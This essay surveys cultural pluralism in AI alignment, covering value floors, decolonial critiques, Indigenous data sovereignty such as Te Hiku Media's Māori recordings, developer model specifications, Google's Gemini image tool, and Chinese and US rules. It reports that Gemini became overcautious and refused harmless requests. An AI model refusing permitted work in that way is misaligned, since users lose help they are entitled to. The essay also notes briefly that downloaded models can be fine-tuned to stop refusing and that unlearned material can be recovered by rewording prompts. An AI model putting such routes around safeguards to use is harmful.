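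They also compare their floor with "coherent extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to align AI with what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. They object that this still makes what people want the test of what is right. They instead base the floor on conditions that almost any goal depends on, such as accurate information.

The most serious objection is that accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness are Western values. Kazeev and Phan concede that their defence comes from a particular tradition, but reply that what matters is how the standards work. Accuracy depends on reality and competence on results, they argue, while a standard for gender roles could only come from asking people what they prefer.

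The reply works for measuring accuracy, since whether a bridge stands doesn't depend on the engineers' culture. But a benchmark that measures how accurate a statement is doesn't measure how much accuracy matters compared with comfort or loyalty. In some societies, families ask a doctor not to tell a dying relative the diagnosis. They may agree with the doctor about all the medical facts and still think that telling the patient would be cruel. Kazeev and Phan would let a model choose its emphasis and give bad news in stages, but not lie, and no benchmark settles whether that is the right limit.

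Their paper also contains a small example of how a preference can slip into a floor. They want models to adapt to local conventions, except for imperial units, which they call an offence "against science and common sense". They are probably joking, but developers could add more serious preferences with the same confidence.

### Moral absolutism as a colonial inheritance

In *Decolonial AI Alignment*, Varshney (2024) argues that no single company's account of right and wrong should apply everywhere. He uses "coloniality" for forms of domination that outlast colonial rule, including the suppression of colonized peoples' knowledge and values. In his view, companies with closed models continue this domination when they treat Western moral philosophy as universally correct. Varshney works at IBM, which supports open models, and describes himself as an American Hindu.

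He gives three reasons. First, companies that offer their models only as an online service do not let other developers truly change the models' values. Second, the companies start from Western theories meant to yield universal rules, and use words such as "helpful" and "harmless" without saying helpful or harmless to whom. Workers who rate answers may lose pay if they do not apply the company's values. Third, companies express values as explicit instructions, although people in many traditions teach them through stories, ritual or dance.

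Varshney's alternative draws on a distinction in Hindu thought. *Sādhāraṇa-dharma* is what is right for everyone, such as telling the truth and not harming living beings. *Viśeṣa-dharma* is what is right for a particular person in a particular situation. A soldier may believe in not harming others and still kill enemies in battle, and a doctor may believe in telling the truth and still lie to protect a patient from shock. Kazeev and Phan's honesty constraint rules out the doctor's lie.

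He sets four requirements for a better system. Developers must be able to adjust the model to their users' values, those values must come from the communities concerned, they need not be written as commands, and the process must be affordable. Under his proposal, a company would release a base model that anyone can download. Communities would then make adapters, which are small sets of adjustments to the model's internal numbers, and share them in an open library. A separate program would choose one or more adapters for each request, depending on the situation.

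Part of this already exists. Jacaranda Health, which runs a digital service for mothers in East Africa, further trained Meta's Llama 2 on Swahili text and on questions about health and farming. But Varshney's program for choosing adapters raises the original problem again. The sister's church, her family and a group of gay Ugandans could each make an adapter, and whoever designed the program would decide which of these adapters shaped her answer.

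Varshney considers the worry that his approach has too few moral limits. He replies that overcoming such paternalistic arguments is part of decolonization. That explains why he distrusts the people who raise the worry, but it doesn't answer the worry itself. He keeps common principles in his design, so he isn't saying that everything is permitted, but he doesn't say when a local duty may override a common one.

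He also acknowledges criticism of Hindu traditions for their treatment of women and of Dalits, who rank below the traditional castes. He cites the reply that Hinduism can be separated from caste and gender hierarchy. Anyone who makes that separation needs a standard for deciding which parts of a tradition to keep.

A value's colonial history doesn't settle whether it is right. British rulers introduced laws against gay sex in many of their colonies, including Uganda and India, so a model that defers to the local majority in those countries may also pass on colonial values. In *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, the literary theorist Homi Bhabha argues that liberalism is not simply a foreign value to many formerly colonized peoples.

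### Universal norms and local customs

The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu thought that some norms are universal but that Westerners often mistake their own customs for such norms. In *Reflections on Cultural Diversity* (2005), he argues that every society needs rules to reconcile the conflicting interests of people who live together. He calls these rules morality in the strict sense and bases them on a version of the Golden Rule, that people should not treat others in ways they would not accept if their positions were reversed. He considers all other rules custom, including most rules about marriage, mourning and music, and thinks they may differ from place to place.

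On this view, people learn universal norms through their own culture. In *Wiredu's Empirical Metaphysics*, Sands traces Wiredu's account to his Akan heritage and says the universals take form in particular languages and norms. A Ghanaian proverb and a Bible verse could therefore teach the same principle.

Wiredu cites the United Nations as evidence of agreement. A government accused of an unprovoked attack denies it or says that it was provoked, but does not answer "so what?" Governments may say this only because it is useful, but it would not be useful if other governments did not accept the rule against unprovoked attacks.

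Wiredu uses polygamy to show the difference between morality and custom. Christian missionaries in Ghana condemned it as immoral. Wiredu imagines asking a man who is about to take a second wife whether he would accept the arrangement if he were one of the wives. Wiredu thinks the man could sincerely say yes, so polygamy passes the test, though it may be unwise for other reasons. Slavery fails the test, and no custom can excuse it. He similarly criticizes Western donors for requiring African countries to hold multi-party elections, as if democracy could not work by consensus.

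A developer could use the test to check for both kinds of mistake. How openly a Ugandan family talks about sex is a matter of custom, and the model should not insist that the brother announce his relationship at dinner. Beating him is different, because hardly anyone would agree to be beaten if they were in his position. The test gives the floor a protection against harm that Kazeev and Phan's four standards do not clearly provide, without relying on a Western tradition.

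The test works best against violence and enslavement, and less well against rules that people would willingly apply to themselves. A father who sincerely believes that homosexuality is a grave sin might say that he would deserve to be thrown out if he were gay. Wiredu might doubt that the father means it, but the test can't prove that he doesn't. Also, in the polygamy example, Wiredu asks only the husband.

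### Minorities within minorities

Susan Moller Okin, an American political philosopher, thought many defences of group rights made the mistake of asking only the husband. *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* describes a tension between equality for women and the preservation of disadvantaged cultures. Many customs concern marriage, sex and children, and the people who speak for a group are often men who benefit from those customs. A government that gives the group more power over its own affairs may give these men more power over women. Okin wrote that when reporters interviewed the wives of polygamous immigrants in France, the women called polygamy barely tolerable in Africa and unbearable in France.

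Women may also defend such customs. In *Susan Okin Responds*, Okin accepts that older women in particular sometimes help to maintain them. She had suggested including younger women in negotiations over group rights, which Bhabha thinks sounds a little like "divide and rule". His warning matters for developers who collect opinions, because picking members who already agree with them is no better than listening only to the elders.

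The same problem can arise in a model. Models often lack information about Ugandans, and gay Ugandans are a minority within that group. A model that matches the national average could serve Ugandans as a whole better while giving the brother worse answers.

A model's overall prediction can be exactly right even when its prediction for every group is wrong. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* gives a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size. In one, 80% of people choose option A, and in the other, 20% do. A model that reverses the two figures still correctly predicts that 50% of people choose A overall, but it is wrong by 60 percentage points for each group. Developers can find such errors by testing groups separately, but they may have too few survey answers from small groups to do so reliably.

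Chandran Kukathas, another political philosopher, gives an answer that doesn't require outsiders to judge a group's customs. He would give minorities no special rights but let them run themselves illiberally, with members who object free to leave, according to *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (Norton, 2021), a review of Kukathas's book *The Liberal Archipelago*.

A person who leaves a cultural group may lose their home, income and family, and a girl who has never been to school may not know where to go. In *Exit, freedom and gender*, Kukathas (2013) recognizes that the right to leave depends on the group, the society outside it and the person's position. Okin worries that the people with the most reason to leave are often the least able to.

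For a model's user, leaving could mean switching to another company's. That is easy for someone with a phone and several choices, but it achieves little if all the models have similar defaults. A student whose school requires a particular chatbot may have no alternative during lessons.

Exit could also mean leaving a perspective without leaving the model. If a church offers an assistant that answers from its own teaching, Kukathas's principle suggests letting people use it. They should be able to tell whose view they are getting and switch back to the general model without the church finding out. A cultural setting that a parent or government controls would not give users this freedom.

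People also have to know that there is something to switch to. A model that matched the majority view on every question might never mention that some Ugandan families accept gay children, or that organizations help people who have been thrown out. But a model could also make it easier to leave a group. The sister can ask it questions she would not dare ask an elder, although this could be dangerous if she shares a phone or the government can read her messages.

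The brother is in a different position because he isn't the user. He cannot change the perspective from which the model advises his sister, and he may never learn that she asked. Her freedom to choose another model doesn't protect him if she likes the answer she gets. So even a developer who lets users choose almost any perspective needs some limits on what the model will help them do to other people.

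## Getting permission for cultural material

A model can affect people who never use it, including some who unknowingly supplied its training data. Suppose that in 1920 an anthropologist wrote down a ceremonial story that a community told only to its initiated members. She published it without the community's permission and died in 1940. A library has since put a scan of her book online, and a company finds it while gathering text to train a model.

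### Why copyright and personal consent are not enough

Copyright does not protect the community in this case. In most countries it ends 50 or 70 years after the author's death, so anyone may now copy the book. Even in 1920, the law would usually have treated the anthropologist as the owner because she wrote the text, while the story has no known author. Copyright also covers particular wording, not ideas or styles, so a company could have used a paraphrase of the story even while the copyright lasted.

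Asking the storyteller would have been better, but he may not have had the right to give the story away. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* quotes a Māori view that information about a family, clan or tribe is "inherently collective", because many people hold it at once. Similarly, a woman who gives a company her family tree also discloses her cousins' ancestors.

People may also consent without realizing it. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, points out that anyone who uploads material to Google's services gives Google the right to create new works from it, a right that may cover training a model (*He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora*, 2022). A dancer who uploads a video of a village festival in effect accepts those terms for everyone filmed.

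### Indigenous data sovereignty

Many Indigenous peoples claim collective authority over such material. Their claim to govern the collection and use of data about them, including their language and knowledge, is called data sovereignty. Supporters often cite Article 31 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007), which gives them the right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge. The article includes oral traditions and doesn't require a work to be recent or have a single author, so it covers the story in the anthropologist's book. But the declaration is not a treaty, and a community can't normally sue a foreign AI company for ignoring it.

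In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles, which set out what this authority should mean in practice. *IKTRACE* (Azin, Caudill et al., 2026) describes them as a response to gaps in existing data standards. The best-known standard, FAIR, requires data to be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. It makes data easier to share but does not address who benefits or who may refuse. The last column below applies the CARE principles to AI.

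| Principle | What it requires | A question for a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Collective benefit | The community gains from the use of its data | Will speakers get a tool they want, or pay for one built from their own recordings? |
| Authority to control | The community decides how others use its data | Can it refuse, or only comment? |
| Responsibility | Users of the data answer to the community and help it build its own skills | Will the company report what it did with the data? |
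| Ethics | The community's rights and welfare come first at every stage | Who could suffer harm from a later use? |

Azin and colleagues call their Inuit partners in the Canadian Arctic rights holders, not merely stakeholders, because the partners have authority to make decisions. The partners wanted proper credit for contributions, such as an elder's new word in Inuinnaqtun, an endangered dialect. They also claimed a right to control how writers portray them. That claim is harder to accept in full because it could extend to fair criticism by outsiders.

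### Te Hiku Media's Māori recordings

Te Hiku Media began in 1990 as a radio station and belongs jointly to five tribes in New Zealand's Far North. Over many years it recorded interviews and community meetings, building an archive of fluent speakers. In May 2013, elders and other native speakers met and adopted two resolutions that directed it towards digital media, to pass on the Māori spoken in their region. The next year it opened an online archive, which was especially useful to tribe members who had moved away (84% of all members, according to 2021 figures).

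Transcribing the archive by hand was slow, so in 2018 Te Hiku set out to teach computers te reo Māori, the Māori language. It asked the public for recordings that it could match with text. About 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings in ten days, totaling 310 hours, according to MIT Technology Review's *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (2022). Te Hiku promised contributors that it would look after their recordings and that they would still own them. It then used the recordings to adapt an open-source speech model from the Mozilla Foundation.

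Te Hiku also wrote a Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship. Under the licence, Te Hiku holds data as a guardian, handles requests for access according to Māori custom, and returns any benefit to the people the data came from. *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022) lists surveillance, discrimination and persecution among the uses the licence forbids. Te Hiku also bars people from using its transcription tool, Kaituhi, to build Māori data sets or language models.

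Contributors have to trust Te Hiku Media's judgement, regardless of what they formally own. When people share recordings through its pronunciation app, Te Hiku becomes the guardian of those recordings and may use them to improve its own models. It describes the licence as a work in progress that it will change as it sees fit. Many contributors would probably not accept such terms from Google, which, unlike Te Hiku, does not belong to their tribes.

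Shortly after Te Hiku released the first version of its recording app, a US translation company asked Māori speakers and academics for voice recordings. Te Hiku's team called this "indigenous data theft", according to ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Azin and colleagues report that Te Hiku has also rejected companies' offers to buy its recordings. Peter-Lucas Jones, who leads Te Hiku, told ITU that "data is the new land". The comparison is imperfect because a company can copy a recording without taking it from anyone. Jones's colleague Keoni Mahelona makes the stronger argument that companies would profit by selling people services built from their own ancestors' knowledge.

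Te Hiku has since built its own tools. In 2019 the government awarded it NZ$13 million for a language platform called Papa Reo (Scoop's *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform*). RNZ, the public broadcaster, reported that the funding was for seven years from 2020, so it is due to end around the end of 2026.

Refusing outside offers has not kept te reo Māori out of commercial models. ChatGPT writes the standard form of the language fluently, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech’s Values* (2026). Te Hiku still controls a collection of good recordings, including regional speech that the standard form leaves out. Te Hiku's speech recognition is 92% accurate for te reo Māori and 82% for speech that mixes it with English, IEEE Spectrum reports. These results show that a community organization can build a working system without giving up its data,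 though doing so would be much harder for a group without public funding or a 30-year archive.

### Aboriginal English and Google

For some groups, the more pressing problem is that existing technology doesn't recognize their speech. About 80% of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people in Australia speak Aboriginal English, a variety with its own grammar and vocabulary. *‘We gotta act white’* (Rodriguez Louro, 2025) reports on Indigenous-led interviews with speakers about voice-operated devices. Interviewees described using a "professional white voice" at home just to phone a friend. Some blamed themselves when a device failed, and one wondered, "am I a real slow learner?" The article does not say how many people took part, so it is unclear how common these experiences are.

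*Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (Hutchinson, Rodríguez Louro et al., 2025) describes a project by Google and the University of Western Australia to improve speech recognition for Aboriginal English speakers. The researchers asked Aboriginal scholars to join an advisory committee before the university had secured funding. An Indigenous-owned company designed the prompts for the recordings, and speakers could record themselves at home. An Indigenous team also collected more than 100 hours of YouTube videos to prepare guidelines for transcribers. Under these guidelines, transcribers keep words borrowed from ancestral languages as speakers say them and add an English translation.

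The university owns the recordings and decides who else may use them, while Google pays for the project and gets a licence for commercial use (Hutchinson 2025, *A partnership with The University of Western Australia to improve speech technology*). This gives speakers more protection than selling the recordings outright would, but less authority than Te Hiku's tribes have. Google chose the project's goal, and Hutchinson and colleagues acknowledge that this prevented Indigenous people from having full control. The contract's clause on Indigenous cultural property is also weak, because it commits the parties only to work together to agree "the extent to which" Australian protocols should apply.

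The paper describes a design but does not report whether speech recognition has improved. Google planned to add Aboriginal English to its services in mid-2026, though AAP's *Google researchers team to teach AI Aboriginal English* reported that the work could take longer.

### What teachers in Hawai'i wanted to know

Public schools in Hawai'i have to teach Hawaiian language and culture, and many teachers there use AI to prepare lessons. In March 2025, researchers held four one-hour workshops with 22 educators at two elementary schools on O'ahu (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026, in *Whose Knowledge Counts?*). They showed the educators real AI outputs, including a maths puzzle about picking pineapples and a chatbot playing Captain Cook. The educators then sketched tools for finding problems in such outputs.

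The educators' concerns about culture fell into five groups:

- factual errors
- superficial references to Hawai'i
- Western accounts of its history
- images that left out the islands' ethnic diversity
- a tendency to treat Hawaiian culture as a thing of the past

One teacher found that ChatGPT had mixed up two traditional stories about the demigod Māui. But the researchers chose the outputs and began each workshop with a talk that covered AI bias, so the workshops don't show how often such problems occur. Most participants found the pineapple puzzle offensive because of the fruit's link with colonization, but some saw no bias in it.

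The most distinctive proposal was a tool that would show who wrote a source, who taught the writer, and who taught that teacher. One participant said that people can interpret the same proverb in very different ways, so its lineage matters more for trust than a citation. Web text rarely includes that information, and training does not preserve it.

Such a tool would need a collection of trusted sources, but some teachers were reluctant to contribute materials they had made for Hawaiian-language classes because they feared that strangers would misuse them online. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the collection on local computers under community control. The participants disagreed about what community control would mean. One group favoured state education officials, another wanted no government involvement, and a third preferred to let each school decide.

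### Restricted knowledge

Permission to record everyday speech does not extend to a secret ceremony, and reproducing the ceremony more faithfully makes the wrong worse. Restrictions can also depend on the audience or the occasion. For example, a story might be reserved for women, or for people at a certain stage of initiation. A chatbot can't verify whether these conditions are met, so a developer that wants to respect them has to withhold the story from everyone. Even testing whether a model can reproduce the story is awkward, because someone has to tell the testers what to look for.

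The Aboriginal English project shows how developers can avoid collecting such material. In earlier research, members of the team had recorded yarning, an Indigenous form of group storytelling and conversation without set questions. People told stories of dispossession, trauma and suicide, and those recordings remain closed to outsiders. In its work for Google, the team instead used prompts about everyday topics such as fishing or going to the shops.

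Painful stories and secret knowledge need different kinds of permission. A woman may decide to share her own memories of a death in her family, but she may have no authority to share a ceremonial song.

*He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* notes that when Indigenous groups withhold knowledge to prevent exploitation, they may also keep it from their own people and so stop passing it on. An archive that admits community members but not companies avoids some of this harm.

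### Before training and after it

A developer can do the most before training. In the Aboriginal English project, Indigenous research assistants are to check every recording and transcript and erase anything unsafe before the team shares the data. No team could check trillions of words of web text this way, but a developer can leave out whole sources, such as the anthropologist's book, when a community asks. Quotations from the book will remain on other sites. The developer should also keep its list of excluded texts confidential, because curious people could use it to find them.

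A licence works best when a company can't get the data without the holder's agreement. Te Hiku's terms work partly because it keeps its recordings on its own platform. A community could not impose similar terms on the use of the anthropologist's book, which is already public and out of copyright. Even a valid licence may be of little use to a small organization that can't afford to sue.

After training, a developer can instruct the model to refuse requests for the story. This is quick, but the model has to recognize the story in a paraphrase or another language, and people who download a model can train it to stop refusing. If the refusal is too broad, it will also block community members who ask about ordinary parts of their own culture.

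Removing material is harder still. Azin and colleagues report that the Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which forbids unauthorized data mining, once demanded that AI repositories delete data taken from it. Deleting a file stops further downloads but doesn't change models that have already trained on it. Training on a story makes small changes to a vast number of internal values that also affect the model's other answers, so there is no single place where an engineer could erase the story.

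The most reliable remedy is to retrain the model without the story, but this is far too expensive to do for each complaint. Machine unlearning methods instead adjust a trained model so that it no longer produces certain material, but researchers have often recovered the material by changing the prompt or training the model a little further.

A community that is willing to share some material on conditions would do better to keep it in a separate database that a model searches when answering. The community can then decide who has access and delete an item immediately. It also needs the company to promise not to save the retrieved text and train on it.

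### Who may consent for a group

Māori organizations have made different choices about working with big companies. *Google Maps Learns to Speak Te Reo Māori with Greater Accuracy* (Tukaki, July 2026) reports that the Māori Language Commission worked with Google to improve the pronunciation of place names. Researchers at the University of Waikato are building their own Māori-led voice model and want tools that speak different dialects, according to *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Maori led sovereign AI* (Te Ao Māori News, 2026). Māori technologist Amber Craig argues that data should stay under Māori control (Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*).

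Permission can apply to particular material without anyone having to speak for a whole people. Te Hiku may refuse access to its recordings because its tribes and contributors entrusted them to it. It doesn't need authority over all Māori to do so, and its refusal doesn't prevent another tribe from sharing its own recordings. This is the best reply to a company that chooses whichever organization says yes and calls that consent, or that argues there is no point in asking because nobody can speak for a divided people.

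Sometimes several groups have a claim to the same story and only one agrees to share it. With restricted knowledge, a developer should wait until all the groups agree, because a group that refuses can still agree later, but publishing a secret can't be undone. For everyday speech, one group's agreement is enough, since its members are sharing their own words.

Leaders can also abuse the power to refuse. Taiuru has proposed five licences, based on Te Hiku's, that incorporate the traditional Māori social hierarchy. That hierarchy may identify the right guardian for a tribe's genealogy, but Okin's warning about elders who benefit from the customs they defend also applies. Suppose a woman publishes an account of the injuries she suffered in a secret initiation. The elders may have authority over the ceremony's songs, but that doesn't entitle them to keep her account out of a model. Similarly,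 a national majority vote doesn't settle whether a small clan should disclose its songs.

### Ownership and free exchange

Waldron's example of a person in San Francisco who draws on many cultures suggests another objection. People have always borrowed stories, recipes and musical styles, and would have borrowed far less if they had needed permission each time. Openness also helps speakers of neglected languages. Google Research's *WAXAL* provides speech data for 27 African languages with more than 100 million speakers, collected with African universities and community organizations. It includes about 1,846 hours of transcribed speech, which anyone may use, even commercially, if they credit the source. Te Hiku itself built on an open model from Mozilla.

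Te Hiku replies that equal access does not bring equal benefit. Its licence says that most Indigenous people may lack the resources to use open-source technology, so giving data away mainly helps those who are already ahead. WAXAL's partners evidently thought the benefits of open release outweighed this drawback. A community can reasonably choose either approach for recordings it has made.

People can also still borrow in most other ways when recordings are controlled. For example, someone who learns Māori and writes a novel in it takes nothing from Te Hiku's archive. IEEE Spectrum reports that about 30% of people in New Zealand know more Māori than a few stock phrases. The government's stated aim for Papa Reo was to let everyone in the country use the language with their devices.

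The objection is stronger against broader claims. New Zealand law recognizes te reo Māori as a *taonga*, or treasure, of the Māori people. If this meant every model needed permission to use Māori, the requirement would restrict Māori developers and learners as well as foreign companies, and someone would have to decide which Māori organization could give permission. Communities have a strong claim to control their private recordings and restricted knowledge, but a much weaker one to control a widely spoken language or a style.

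### When only outsiders' accounts remain

A community that refuses permission may leave its critics or careless visitors to describe it. Azin and colleagues note that much of the Indigenous knowledge online exists in limited forms created by outsiders. A model trained on those accounts will still answer questions about the community, even if the community refuses to provide better ones.

For ordinary cultural content, this is a serious drawback. But a community that keeps its archive closed could still publish an account for outsiders or correct a model's mistakes, though either would add work for people who already have too much. It could also build something better itself, as Jones proposes. Scoop quotes him as calling 50% accuracy in te reo Māori "just unacceptable" and arguing for investment in Māori-led organizations.

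Developers can also treat outsiders' accounts more carefully. Azin and colleagues tested software for finding references to Indigenous knowledge in 417 public documents about the Canadian Arctic. They worked with Inuit partners to develop nine categories, such as food, governance and land. The software also assessed whether the documents portrayed communities as contributors or passive subjects. An expert reviewed a fifth of the names and terms that one part of the software found, and accepted 94.87% of that sample. This shows that software can find such references, but not that the documents are accurate. The communities have not yet checked the results.

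The team considered its approach safe for protected knowledge because all the documents were public. The anthropologist's book is public too.

Asking the community for a more accurate version of the story in that book would repeat the original wrong. The community may prefer that an inaccurate version stay in circulation, because it conceals the real one. The developer should leave the text out, and the model can tell anyone who asks that the story exists and that only the community may tell it.

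## Leaving the decision to developers or governments

A community can ask a developer to leave a ceremonial story out of a model, but the developer usually decides whether to agree. The developer also decides how the model answers the Ugandan woman who asks about her gay brother, a question on which no community can give or refuse permission. Governments have begun to limit these decisions, and some are funding their own models.

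### The developers' rulebooks

OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, each publish a long document on how their models should behave. OpenAI announced the current edition of its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. This edition rests on five values: the model should stay faithful to what people intend, do as little harm as possible, be honest and open, support people's agency and show care.

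Local norms fall under the value of care, which includes following "relevant social and professional norms" and attending to the circumstances of the people affected. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI added a default on following such norms and guidance on using earlier conversations and other context to work out what a user wants.

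The word "relevant" doesn't specify whose norms apply. For the woman in Uganda, they could be her parents', her church's or those of her brother's friends. Her brother counts as someone affected, so the model should consider him even though he isn't the user. But OpenAI also wants the model to strengthen people's ability to choose for themselves, and she may choose to side with her parents.

On moral questions, the February 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec told the model to describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side, except that it should call clear violations of human rights, such as slavery, wrong. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* reported that an earlier edition let businesses that built products on the model override its default neutrality. The approach has probably not changed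 much, since *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found the old and new texts similar in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases, which include most conflicts between cultural values.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* has a more direct role in training, and the company calls it the final authority on Claude's character. The edition by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) lists several Claude models as contributors. Anthropic wants Claude to be "fair and trustworthy by people across the political spectrum" (quoted in *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*). By default, Claude should give balanced information, use neutral terms and present several perspectives where there is no factual or moral consensus. Businesses can change these defaults within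 limits. Anthropic also asks Claude to be wary of reducing the world's diversity.

Both companies therefore prefer balance to matching the local majority, and both add a minimum set of values. Anthropic's absolute prohibitions cover extreme cases, such as help with biological weapons or child sexual abuse material, and would not apply to a family argument in Uganda.

The political spectrum also differs between countries. A position on gay rights that Americans consider moderate may be at one end of the Ugandan debate, or outside it. A developer that tests its model for fairness between American conservatives and liberals still doesn't know whether Ugandans would find it fair.

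The rulebooks describe how the companies intend their models to behave, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as intended. In the audit of advice to users from ten countries, models from both companies tended to give individualist advice on family matters. The dilemmas partly favored such answers, so this doesn't prove that the models broke their rules. But a company that tests for balance mainly on elections and abortion could easily miss a consistent slant in advice about marriage.

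### Google's hidden rule about pictures of people

In February 2024, Google gave its Gemini chatbot a tool for generating images of people, then switched it off about three weeks later. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users had received historically inaccurate pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and that the tool had apparently refused to draw white people.

Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gave the company's explanation. Google's users come from all over the world, and someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may not want to see only one ethnicity. Google had therefore tuned the tool to show a range of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, said that two things went wrong:

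- The tuning did not account for requests that clearly should not produce a range.
- Over time, the model became much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some responses had offended users and shown bias. He promised new product guidelines and better testing before launches, according to Michigan Public (2024).

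Google's aim was reasonable, because a tool without any correction would also have had a cultural default, as DALL-E 2's pictures of CEOs had shown. But Google mistakenly applied the correction even when the request or the historical setting already determined who should appear. Testers would probably have noticed this if they had tried the tool on a list of historical figures.

Accuracy can settle what a German soldier looked like in 1943, but not who should appear in a picture of "football players". The players shown could reflect the world's population, the user's country or professional players. A user in Seoul might find a carefully mixed team as odd as a user in London would find an entirely white one. Raghavan doesn't say which standard Google used or who chose it.

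Users couldn't see the rule, so they had to infer it from strange pictures, and many mistook an engineering failure for a political programme. A published rule might have been just as unpopular, but critics could have pointed out the problem with historical subjects before the launch. Google could also have let users choose the range themselves.

### China's rules on values

China has required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" since August 2023. The Communist Party lists twelve, including prosperity, democracy, harmony and patriotism. Most governments would endorse words like these, but the rules also prohibit more specific things, such as inciting people to subvert state power. The rules don't cover models that companies or universities develop but don't offer to the public in mainland China.

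The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, turns the general duty into tests that a company can run. Before collecting text from a source, the company has to check a random sample, and it may not use the source if more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information. It has to check again after collection. When it tests the finished model, at least 90% of sampled outputs must be free of 31 types of risk. A related draft standard on training data, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists violations of core socialist values first among the risks, before discrimination.

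The standard counts a whole website as one source. If 600 of a local news site's 10,000 articles contain forbidden material, the share is 6%, and the company has to leave out the other 9,400 too, including any on weddings, recipes and local history. Excluding the whole site is a much cruder filter than removing the 600 articles, though the company also has to filter whatever it keeps. The standard also requires companies that need foreign data to combine them "reasonably" with domestic data, and it counts sources in Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan as foreign.

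The standard also limits censorship to some extent. Under it, a model should refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously designed to produce forbidden content, and answer all others. But developers should bring the model's statements closer to "mainstream perception", which could work against legal minority views.

Chinese companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, helped draft these requirements, along with universities and state bodies. The standard is formally a recommendation, but it supports the process companies use to register their services with regulators. The introduction to the English translation questions how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

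China actively enforces its wider AI rules. People's Daily Online's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that authorities removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and dealt with over 2,400 websites and apps in a national campaign. The campaign targeted false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors, so these figures don't show how strictly officials enforce the rule on socialist values.

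China also promotes the data it wants developers to use. *Why data may become China's most durable advantage in the AI race* (Chen, 2026) says the country treats language resources as strategic infrastructure. An alliance to develop training text that reflects "mainstream values" held a working meeting in June, according to *主流价值语料生态联盟召开工作会* (People's Daily Online, 2026). *中文互联网基础语料4.0发布，数据量120GB* (TMTPost, 2026) reports that China's cybersecurity association released 120 gigabytes of Chinese internet data in September. If all of it were plain text, it would contain about 40 billion Chinese characters, at the usual three bytes each, which is small compared with the trillions of words in a large model's training data.

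Political control does not necessarily give a model the country's everyday values. *The American Ghost in the Machine* found that when the prompt named no country, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 gave survey answers much closer to those of Americans than to those of Chinese respondents. The test came before the 2025 standard took effect, but the duty to uphold socialist values already applied. A list of forbidden political content can therefore leave a model's answers about family or work almost unchanged.

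### The American rule on neutrality

The Gemini pictures reappeared as an argument for regulation in July 2025, when President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). The order does not name Google, but its first example is a major AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. The order attributes these changes to training that put diversity requirements ahead of accuracy. Google had attributed the same failure to tuning that went further than the company intended.

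The order covers only the language models that federal agencies buy, and states that the government should be hesitant to regulate what private companies sell to others. Its first principle is that models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Its second is that models must be neutral, and developers may not intentionally build in "partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Developers can meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing information such as their written specifications and the standing instructions they give the model.

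| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Services for the public in mainland China | Language models that federal agencies buy |
| Main requirement on values | Uphold core socialist values | Avoid hidden partisan or ideological judgements |
| Checks | Samples of training data and outputs, registration | Vendors' documents and, in some contracts, government tests |
| Possible penalty | Suspension of the service | Loss of the contract and some of the cost of removing the model |

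The Chinese rule prohibits companies from offering the public a chatbot that rejects the required values, while the American rule limits the politics only of chatbots sold to the federal government.

However, the American order also takes a political position. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion a destructive ideology and lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among that ideology's concepts, but it gives no example of a conservative ideology in a model's answers. Researchers disagree about how well tests of unconscious bias predict behaviour, and a truthful model should be able to explain the evidence on both sides. A developer afraid of losing a contract might instead train the model to avoid the subject.

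*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) gave agencies detailed instructions in December 2025. They must at least ask vendors for the rules on acceptable use, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users and a way to report answers that violate the principles. For more sensitive uses, they can also ask for the standing instructions, the filters and the results of political bias tests, such as comparisons of the model's answers to matched pairs of questions. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

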